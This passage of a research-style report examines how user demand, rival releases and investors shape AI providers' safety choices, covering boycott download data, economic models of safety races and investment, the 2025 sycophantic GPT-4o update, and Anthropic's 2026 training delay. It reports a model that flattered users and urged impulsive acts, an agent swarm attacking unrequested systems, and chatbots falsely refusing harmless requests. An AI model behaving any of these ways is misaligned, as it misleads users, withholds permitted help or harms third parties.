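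The most detailed figures come from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that Americans deleted ChatGPT almost four times as often on that Saturday as on the day before. Over the first four days, uninstalls were about three times their average for the previous month. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on Friday and a further 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Downloads of Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also grew a little faster than usual.

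ChatGPT lost far fewer users than the uninstalls suggest. Its daily users in the United States fell by 13% on Saturday, but by Sunday they were only 2% below the previous week. Website visits were down more, by 17%. Downloads and uninstalls can multiply within a day because they start from a small base, and Lee does not give the number of people involved. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's daily users worldwide rose by 10% on Monday, but that increase equaled less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's audience, and ChatGPT's daily use grew by 3% the same day.

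The people who switched were also rewarding Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon, rather than for making a cautious chatbot, and its new users gave up nothing when it refused. Some of them probably wanted to punish OpenAI or oppose the Trump administration. Someone can admire Anthropic's decision and still be annoyed when its model won't answer a question about household chemicals. The campaign is good evidence that a company's public conduct can get consumers to switch quickly, but weak evidence that they will tolerate more refusals.

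Claude kept growing after the first wave. In card payments by about 28 million American consumers, the number paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). But the rise had begun before the boycott. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* notes that record spending in January and February coincided with both a Super Bowl advertisement and coverage of the Pentagon dispute. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* names Claude Cowork and other new Anthropic tools as reasons for new subscriptions. The card data cannot isolate the boycott's effect because they do not show how much Claude would have grown without it.

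OpenAI kept adding paying subscribers quickly, according to BusinessGhana. ChatGPT also retained a larger share of its new users than Claude did, though The Next Web reports that the gap was closing. ChatGPT's worldwide audience continued to grow through the rest of the year.

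## Economic models of competition over capability and safety

A provider considering a safeguard has to guess how many users it would lose and which rivals would gain them. Economists often approach such questions with a logit model, which turns the appeal of each option into a market share. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers.

### A worked example of users leaving

Each user gives every service a score and picks the one with the highest. The score is the service's general appeal plus a personal element that varies by chance. Under a standard assumption about how that personal element varies, the shares follow a simple formula:

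share of a service = e^(its appeal) ÷ the sum of e^(appeal) over all services

Here e is about 2.718, and appeal is measured in utility units. A gap of 0.2 units is fairly small. If two services that far apart had the market to themselves, 55% of users would choose the more appealing one.

Suppose provider A has 40% of users, and its rivals B, C and D have 30%, 20% and 10%. A adds a safeguard that sometimes refuses harmless requests, which lowers its appeal by 0.2. Its term in the formula shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.2), or 0.819, while the rivals' terms stay the same:

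new share of A = (0.40 × 0.819) ÷ (0.40 × 0.819 + 0.60) = 0.327 ÷ 0.927 = 35.3%

A loses 4.7 percentage points, or about 12% of its users. The rivals' shares all grow by the same factor, to 32.3%, 21.6% and 10.8%. B therefore receives half of the users who leave A, C a third and D a sixth, in proportion to their earlier shares. If D stood for using no AI at all, five-sixths of those users would move to another service, a diversion share of 83%.

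If all four providers added the same safeguard, every term would shrink by the same factor and nobody's share would change. A provider could therefore refuse to adopt a safeguard alone but still support a rule requiring it of everyone.

In this model, users can leave for an unregulated rival, but the number who do depends only on how popular that rival already is. This assumption is probably wrong for refusals. If D is the only service that answers everything, people who leave A over a refusal should be especially likely to choose it, yet the simple logit predicts that only a sixth of them will. Nested logit models relax the assumption by grouping similar services.

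### A race to build the first powerful AI

The logit example holds rivals' behavior fixed, but in a race, each developer's level of care depends on what it expects the others to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

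Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its own "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

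Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times its enmity. But the team also adds x to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

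safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
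| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does. Less obviously, so does giving teams information about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay in contention, and when all capabilities are public, the leading team takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' can't respond in these ways, so they are the safest.

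Adding teams lowers the risk in one situation, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only the weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

This model describes a race to build something, in which there is one winner and only the winner's precautions matter. It has no customers or prices, so it cannot represent users leaving for an unregulated rival. It supports a version of the pressure claim in which the prize itself makes developers hurry, but it is a poor guide to a provider that loses a few percent of its users and can win them back with its next release.

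*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from stopping completely to top speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate below that top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own model improves and less as its rival's does.

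For example, suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and that safety research moves at half of top speed. If both firms instead keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year without any risk, so racing adds 5 percentage points of growth. In the simplest version, where the risk is constant once the firms are past the safe level, racing is worse for them only if it brings a disaster risk of more than about 5% a year. That threshold is high, partly because the firms count only their own lost profits and not the damage to everyone else.

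When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone). When the risk is high, racing is not an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both possible equilibria, so two firms could keep racing even though both would prefer to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. By contrast, information is dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what others do, so it only helps them decide how much to gamble. Firms that can respond to each other have a reason not to try for a lead in the first place. Providers that release new models every few months are probably closer to this case. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, though,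 so customers have no third one to turn to. A third firm that ignored the risk would presumably make it harder for the others to hold back.

### Scrutiny of large providers

A small company may compete with a large one partly because it faces less scrutiny. When a well-known model produces something dangerous, its provider faces bad press and questions from regulators. A new company has fewer users who might find such problems, and some rules apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) calculates how much less scrutiny could help a new company.

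Jagadeesan and colleagues represent each company's AI by a linear regression, which is much simpler but improves with data in a similar way. For every training example, one answer is best for performance and a somewhat different one is best for safety. Each company chooses how many examples to label with each kind of answer. The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard, so it must use more of the safety answers. Users all pick the model that performs better. The researchers then ask how many examples the newcomer needs to match the established company.

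A newcomer without a safety standard needs only a limited number of training examples to match an established company that has one, even if the established company has unlimited data. More data removes the errors that come from having seen too few examples, but not the performance lost by training partly toward different answers to meet the safety standard. The newcomer has only errors from too few examples, so it can catch up by adding data.

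If the established company's data is also limited, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data that company has. Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate this with an estimate of how fast language models improve with data. When the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about the same amount. Over a middle range, a 16-fold increase in the established company's data raises the amount the newcomer needs only about 8-fold. Beyond that range, the amount the newcomer needs stops growing.

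The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if it has to meet a standard too. Each time the performance gain from its looser standard is halved, the newcomer needs roughly 8 times as much data to enter the market, or roughly 15 times as much if the gain is already small. Even an imperfect standard for small companies could therefore remove much of the benefit of being small.

In the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, users can leave for a less scrutinized rival, and they all do as soon as it performs better. Of the models in this section, it comes closest to the claim that demand for capability displaces users to less careful alternatives. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that watching large companies more closely could increase competition but lead to "a race to the bottom for safety". They do not estimate how much harm would result.

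The economic model probably exaggerates how many users would move. Real users have habits, and some pay for privacy or prefer a company they trust. The calculation also stops when the newcomer enters the market. If the newcomer then won most of the users, reporters and regulators would start to watch it as well. The whole effect depends on safety training making an AI model perform worse. When the safe answer and the best answer are nearly the same, the newcomer needs far more data to compete. Some safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for misuse, need not change the AI model's answers.

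### Safety spending by a provider and its clients

A firm that builds a product on a provider's model has its own reason to care about safety, since it may lose money when the model makes a mistake. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a single provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The paper considers only everyday accidents of this kind, not catastrophic risks.

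The provider and its clients act in this order:

1. The provider decides how many examples to collect for safety training.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each client decides how many safety examples of its own to add.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

A client's cost for each unit it sells, before the fee, is

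cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the number of examples the client collects and n is the number the provider collects. The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how expensive it is to fall short of that. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general examples carry over to the client's own task. If ρ is 0.5, the provider needs 10,000 examples to do as much good as 100 of the client's. The exponent β describes how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, four times as much effective training halves the accident part of the cost.

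A client adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves, which sets a target for the total, k + n^ρ. If the target is 100, the client adds 40 when the provider's work is worth 60, and 80 when it is worth only 20. As long as clients are still adding examples, the provider's effort changes who pays for safety but not how safe the product is.

Clients tend to set this target higher than would be best for the combined profits of the provider and all its clients. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its competitors. Those customers are a gain for the client but mostly a transfer within the industry. With five clients whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the client that makes it as to the industry. If β is 0.5, each client's target is then about 75% above the level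 that maximizes joint profits.

This is overinvestment only from the industry's point of view. In the same example, the clients' target is slightly below the best level once customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products are included. Even that measure omits the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because it pays the full cost of its safety training but gets back only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the provider charges by subscription, capturing half of what each client gains from the model. While clients are still adding their own examples, the provider then collects only a quarter as many as would maximize joint profits. The clients would be better off if they all paid for more, but each bargains alone. With enough clients, the provider may do so much training that they stop adding examples. The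 product's safety then depends only on the provider, and underinvestment leaves customers with more accidents.

In the main version of Tsoy's model, clients can use the provider's AI model or do without AI, and their customers can switch only between firms that use the same AI model, so nobody can leave for an unregulated rival. In an appendix, Tsoy lets clients threaten to move to another provider or to an open-weight model. The threat lowers the fee they pay but doesn't change safety investment. If clients actually moved to an open-weight model, total investment would generally be lower, because no provider would be doing safety training that benefits all clients.

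Clients stay careful after such a move because they still suffer the losses from accidents, which is plausible for a bank or a travel agency. Someone who wants help with fraud doesn't suffer those losses, so Tsoy's result is little reassurance about people who switch models to misuse them.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never lowers total safety investment, whether it applies to the provider or to its clients, though a strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different conclusion. In their basic model, a provider builds a general-purpose model and one specialist firm adapts it for a particular use. They first agree on how to split the revenue. The provider then raises the model's safety from zero, and the specialist can raise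 it further. Revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is proportional to the square of the improvement it makes.

Suppose the provider and the specialist split the revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, and improving safety by some amount costs the square of that amount. Without regulation, the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

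Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below its current level. The provider can then stop investing altogether, because the specialist will do all the work itself as long as it still earns slightly more than nothing. The provider's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, while its costs fall from 0.0625 to zero. The product ends up at 0.49, less safe than before the rule.

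By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would cause a larger loss, bringing safety down to 0.38. A minimum of 0.30 would have no effect, because the provider would lose too much revenue by stopping. A minimum of 0.50 or more could not lower safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule backfires.

Rules for both firms can avoid the problem. If the provider has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product a level of 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than without any rule. Both firms would have liked to invest more even without rules, but neither could rely on the other to do its part.

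Two assumptions seem to explain most of the difference from Tsoy's result. The first is how the downstream firm responds when the provider does less. Tsoy's clients aim for a fixed total, so they make up the shortfall. The specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done, unless a rule forces it to add more. The second is when the firms bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on how to split the revenue before anyone invests, so the provider keeps its half even when it leaves the work to the specialist. Tsoy's provider bargains after investing and gets a lower fee if its clients still have expensive training to do.

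Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs, the absence of competing clients, and the absence of a bargaining process like his own model's. The absence of competing clients probably matters least, because in Tsoy's formulas a client's safety spending doesn't depend on what other clients spend. Most firms buy access to a finished AI model, which fits Tsoy's order of events better. The backfiring result is more relevant to a provider and a specialist that sign a contract before they develop a product together.

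Users also have no unregulated rival to switch to in Laufer and colleagues' model. It has only one provider and one specialist, and if either withdraws, both earn nothing. Customers appear only as revenue that rises with safety. The rule backfires because the provider does less, not because users leave.

### Users who check the regulator

Tsoy and Laufer and colleagues assume that someone enforces the rules. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) treat enforcement as a choice that costs money. In their model, users decide whether to adopt an AI system, its creators decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. Members of each group tend to copy those who are doing better, so profitable behavior spreads. Models of this kind, called evolutionary, do not require anyone to be fully rational or well informed.

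In the basic version of the model, regulation fails. Regulators receive their funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce anything, so those that avoid the cost of enforcement do better and the others copy them. Creators then have no reason to pay for safety. Users adopt the unsafe system if it is still better than nothing, and otherwise go without. Harsher penalties for creators don't help, because regulators don't impose them.

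Alalawi and colleagues first model a reward for regulators who catch unsafe creators. This works only partly, because once creators comply, regulators have nobody left to catch and stop enforcing the rules. Unsafe creators then return, and the cycle can start again.

In a variant called conditional trust, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that stops enforcing the rules then loses these users and the funding that comes with them. In one set of simulations, the funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, so when creators comply, the regulator gains from enforcing if more than one user in eight behaves this way. Safety costs creators 0.5 and the penalty for not complying is 1.5, so even with full enforcement they gain from complying only if more than a third of users are ready to adopt an approved system. Above these levels, safe development, enforcement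 and adoption support one another.

If enforcement costs 5 instead, it is never worthwhile, even when every user is discerning. Conditional trust can then leave users worse off, because they reject unsafe systems that would still have been useful to them. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments subsidize good regulators and help the public learn which ones are reliable.

Users in this model can adopt AI or abstain, but they cannot switch to an unregulated rival. Alalawi and colleagues suggest future research on users' choice between AI systems and on companies that move to countries with lighter rules. Adding that choice could strengthen their result for users who want protection, since these users could switch to an approved service without giving up AI. It would probably weaken the result for people who want AI to help them harm others, because they have no reason to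 care whether a regulator has approved the system.

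## How users' demand changes what providers do

Users' demand puts pressure on providers only if providers act on what their customers want. Providers learn this through different channels, of which revenue is the slowest. A subscriber who cancels seldom explains why, and a firm that dislikes its model may keep paying until its contract ends. Investors also watch revenue, both current and expected. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced a funding round in early 2026, its revenue was running at $14 billion a year and had grown tenfold in each of the previous three years. It also noted that AI companies become riskier for their backers the longer they take to turn a profit. A company in that position has a reason to pursue growth even if its current customers are satisfied.

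Providers can learn more quickly how users react to a new version of a model by running an A/B test on live traffic. They give the new version to a small group of users and compare that group's reactions with those of other users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company measures in ChatGPT: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Such tests miss people who have already left, harm that takes months to appear, and harm to people other than the user.

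User ratings can also enter training directly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If one of those signals comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences change the model without a manager deciding on each change.

Public rankings and rivals' releases put pressure on providers by inviting comparison between models. Pasch found that models lose votes on LMArena when they refuse requests, and anyone choosing a model can see the resulting rank. A provider can also respond to a rival's release before losing any customers. Pressure from rivals, users and investors is hard to separate, because a provider that fears a rival usually fears losing users to it, and its investors worry about the same thing.

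### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI said it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

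An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 if the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65 if the two signals count equally. Once users' ratings count for more than a third of the total, training pushes the model toward flattery, even though nobody at the company has asked for it.

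OpenAI could have stopped the update before launch. Its automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some of its expert testers, who talk with each model before release, thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were reacting mostly to its tone and style, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. OpenAI gave the users' results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

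OpenAI watched early use of the new version for two days and concluded by Sunday that it was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Users' approval was clearly decisive in this launch. OpenAI wrote that it went ahead because test users reacted positively, and that this was the wrong call. The account is more believable because a company gains little by admitting such a mistake. OpenAI does not mention rivals or investors, though they may also have made it more eager for a model that people liked.

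The case is weaker evidence that users push providers to make models more capable. The people in the test rewarded how the model spoke, which fits Caoui's finding that style accounted for about two-fifths of what voters gained from a year of new models. Users also helped to reverse the update, because OpenAI watched their feedback, among other signals, that weekend. OpenAI had judged the model favorably after a brief test with a few users, but reached the opposite conclusion after releasing it to everyone.

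OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as its personality or its tendency to make things up, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests show that users like the model. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each release.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI made a second reversal over GPT-4o in August 2025. It had removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", who subscribe to two of its paid plans. These users had told the company that they needed more time to move some of their work, such as brainstorming for creative projects, and preferred the older model's conversational style.

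OpenAI almost certainly brought back GPT-4o because users protested. The reversal came too quickly for quarterly revenue or a rival's new model to explain it, and OpenAI gives the same reason. The protest worked partly because paying subscribers took part. OpenAI restored the model for them, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes, but not for free users. It is unclear whether many subscribers had canceled by then or only said they might.

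The protest also shows that users don't always want the newest model. GPT-5 was OpenAI's new flagship, but these subscribers wanted its predecessor, GPT-4o. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, which OpenAI had tried to reduce in April. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as part of a product launch, so bringing it back did not loosen a safeguard in the usual sense. Still, a provider that wanted to retire a model because people relied on it too much would probably face the same protest.

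OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, and the company argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had made the change easier. Both newer models let users adjust the tone of answers, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), a summary of the announcement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

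The 0.1% figure makes the group still using GPT-4o look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month. If half of them opened it on a given day, 0.1% would be about 450,000 people. Most users had no access to GPT-4o because they didn't pay. If one user in twelve had a paid plan, as in December 2026, and subscribers were as active as everyone else, about 1.2% of subscribers still chose the old model each day. OpenAI evidently judged that disappointing them was acceptable, though it had given in to a louder group six months earlier.

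### Fewer refusals and an adult version

According to the same summary, OpenAI's January 2026 announcement also included plans to reduce false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request, and to introduce a version of ChatGPT for adults with less restrictive content filters.

Removing false refusals and offering an adult version have different consequences for safety. A false refusal annoys the user and protects nobody, so a provider can remove it without reducing safety. Pasch's results suggest there are many false refusals. An adult version would allow content that the company had deliberately blocked, and it would depend on keeping children out.

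The survey by Awan and colleagues showed that users of AI services had complained about censorship, but OpenAI could also have wanted an adult version to attract new subscribers or to compete with more permissive models such as Grok. The adult version was still a plan at the end of January 2026, so it is evidence of what OpenAI was willing to consider, but weaker evidence that complaints had removed a safeguard. Later in the year, Anthropic changed its model Claude Fable 5 after complaints, which is a separate case.

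### OpenAI's "code red"

On December 1, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company was in a "code red" over the quality of ChatGPT, according to journalists who obtained his internal memo or spoke to people who knew of it. Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). PPC Land reports that the agents were for health and shopping, and that a personal assistant called Pulse was also delayed. OpenAI also temporarily moved staff between teams and held daily calls about ChatGPT, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

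The memo's immediate cause was Google's Gemini 3, which was released in November and beat OpenAI's models on industry benchmarks (Goldman, 2025). Goldman points out that Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT threatened its search business.

A rival's model mattered to OpenAI because people could switch to it. Android Authority reported that Gemini was catching up with ChatGPT in active users, and PPC Land notes that Google's share price soared after the release. The press reports don't show what worried Altman most. It may have been users who had already left, users he expected to leave, or the effect of losing the lead on OpenAI's next funding round.

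His priorities give a better idea of what he thought users wanted. He asked for ChatGPT to be more personalized, faster and more reliable, and to answer a wider range of questions. Most of these changes would make the existing product more pleasant to use and wouldn't require a much more capable model. The last request is ambiguous, because a chatbot can answer more questions by knowing more or by refusing less.

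The projects that Altman delayed are just as important as evidence that users' demand puts pressure on providers. By delaying advertising, OpenAI put keeping its users ahead of earning more from them. The delay to agents suggests that competition for users can slow some kinds of capability, at least for a while, including agents that act on their own, which raise safety problems that a faster chatbot does not. ChatGPT was offering GPT-5.2 by late January 2026. The memo may have sped up that model's release, but a new model within two months doesn't prove this, because OpenAI had already been releasing models frequently.

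### Anthropic's delay and release pause

Anthropic made the opposite kind of decision a year later. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this and other voluntary steps as a demonstration of the company's belief in the laws he was proposing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was ready to extend the delay if progress by January was too slow.

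Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, which affects customers more directly. It had found that the classifiers it uses to screen requests and answers for signs of misuse were not good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei describing the results as "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". The pause pushed back some launches and has no fixed end, since it lasts until the classifiers improve. Separately, the company limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

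Other steps took staff time. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). They included several of the most senior people working on capabilities.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the time on later stages of training. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a sacrifice in any case. Outsiders may eventually be able to tell whether Anthropic had planned this, because it has given evaluators from METR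 (a nonprofit that tests AI models), SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. The delay affected one step in a process that had become much faster. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

Customers probably did not ask for either measure. A firm that pays for Claude wants the next model, and the release pause withholds it. Amodei had given safety reasons for slowing down two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Polls show that most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly, but those who were Anthropic's customers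 had no way to ask for it.

Investors do not seem to have forced the decision either, and they did not punish it. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. ABC News gives no reason for the rise, and one day's trading can reflect many things, but it does not suggest that shareholders will immediately sell their shares when a company delays a model.

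Politics is a more likely influence. The essay calls on Congress to require every frontier company to assess and test its models and to slow down when safety lags behind. A company that has already accepted some delay can argue for such rules more convincingly, and it loses less if its rivals must slow down too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause on its own, so the new delay also answered doubts about whether it would ever do so.

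Amodei's theory is that caution can survive competition through a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes others copy its practices. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He mentions only briefly that customers sometimes have a similar effect. By his account, then, employees have put more pressure on providers to be careful than users have.

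The theory also gives Anthropic a reason to keep up with its rivals. Amodei argues that a leading company has more influence over the others' practices, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this draws other companies into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward safer practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards fall far short of what is needed. He also suspects that some job candidates cite a safety practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

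Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. These decisions count against the strongest version of the pressure claim, that a provider releases whatever it can sell. But Anthropic could afford them more easily than a struggling company could, since its revenue was growing by almost half in a single quarter. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, 1,386 people who work at frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They were describing competition between companies and countries, and did not say how much of the pressure comes from customers.

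### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay seems to affect Anthropic's position in the race much more than it affects when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

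The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its staff have learned in the meantime, so it recovers most of the lost time.

Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and he wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated how far each version would push back two milestones if companies kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

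| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that even a repeated wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one.

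These figures don't measure the benefit of better security or alignment, which was the stated purpose of the training delay. If six weeks of work prevented the theft of the model's weights, it could be worth far more than 2 or 3 days. As evidence about competition, though, the estimate suggests that Anthropic gave up little technical progress, and that the most effective kinds of restraint need not be the ones customers notice. A waiting period for internal research would let Anthropic sell a new model at once, while the release pause withholds models from paying customers.

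## Whether open and closed models replace each other

A restriction on a closed model achieves less if the model's users see an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw, as a good replacement. Economists call this substitution and commonly measure it in two ways.

The diversion ratio from product A to product B is the fraction of the use lost by A that goes to B. If Claude loses 100 requests and Gemini gains 30 of them, the ratio from Claude to Gemini is 30%. Claude's diversion share is the sum of the ratios from Claude to every other service. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in the use of B when the price of A rises by 1%. It is close to zero if A's customers hardly consider B.

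Demirer and colleagues write that the ideal test would give randomly chosen users access to a model and withhold it from others. They could not run this test, so they and other researchers have studied what happens when a new model comes out or a price changes.

### What new models take from old ones

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and looked closely at three releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced its predecessor, as Demirer and colleagues also found. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model from Google, was soon used more than the models Fradkin compared it with, but their use did not fall at the same time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led many benchmarks, also grew without a visible drop in the use of other models. Fradkin concludes that some releases replace existing models while others bring new use.

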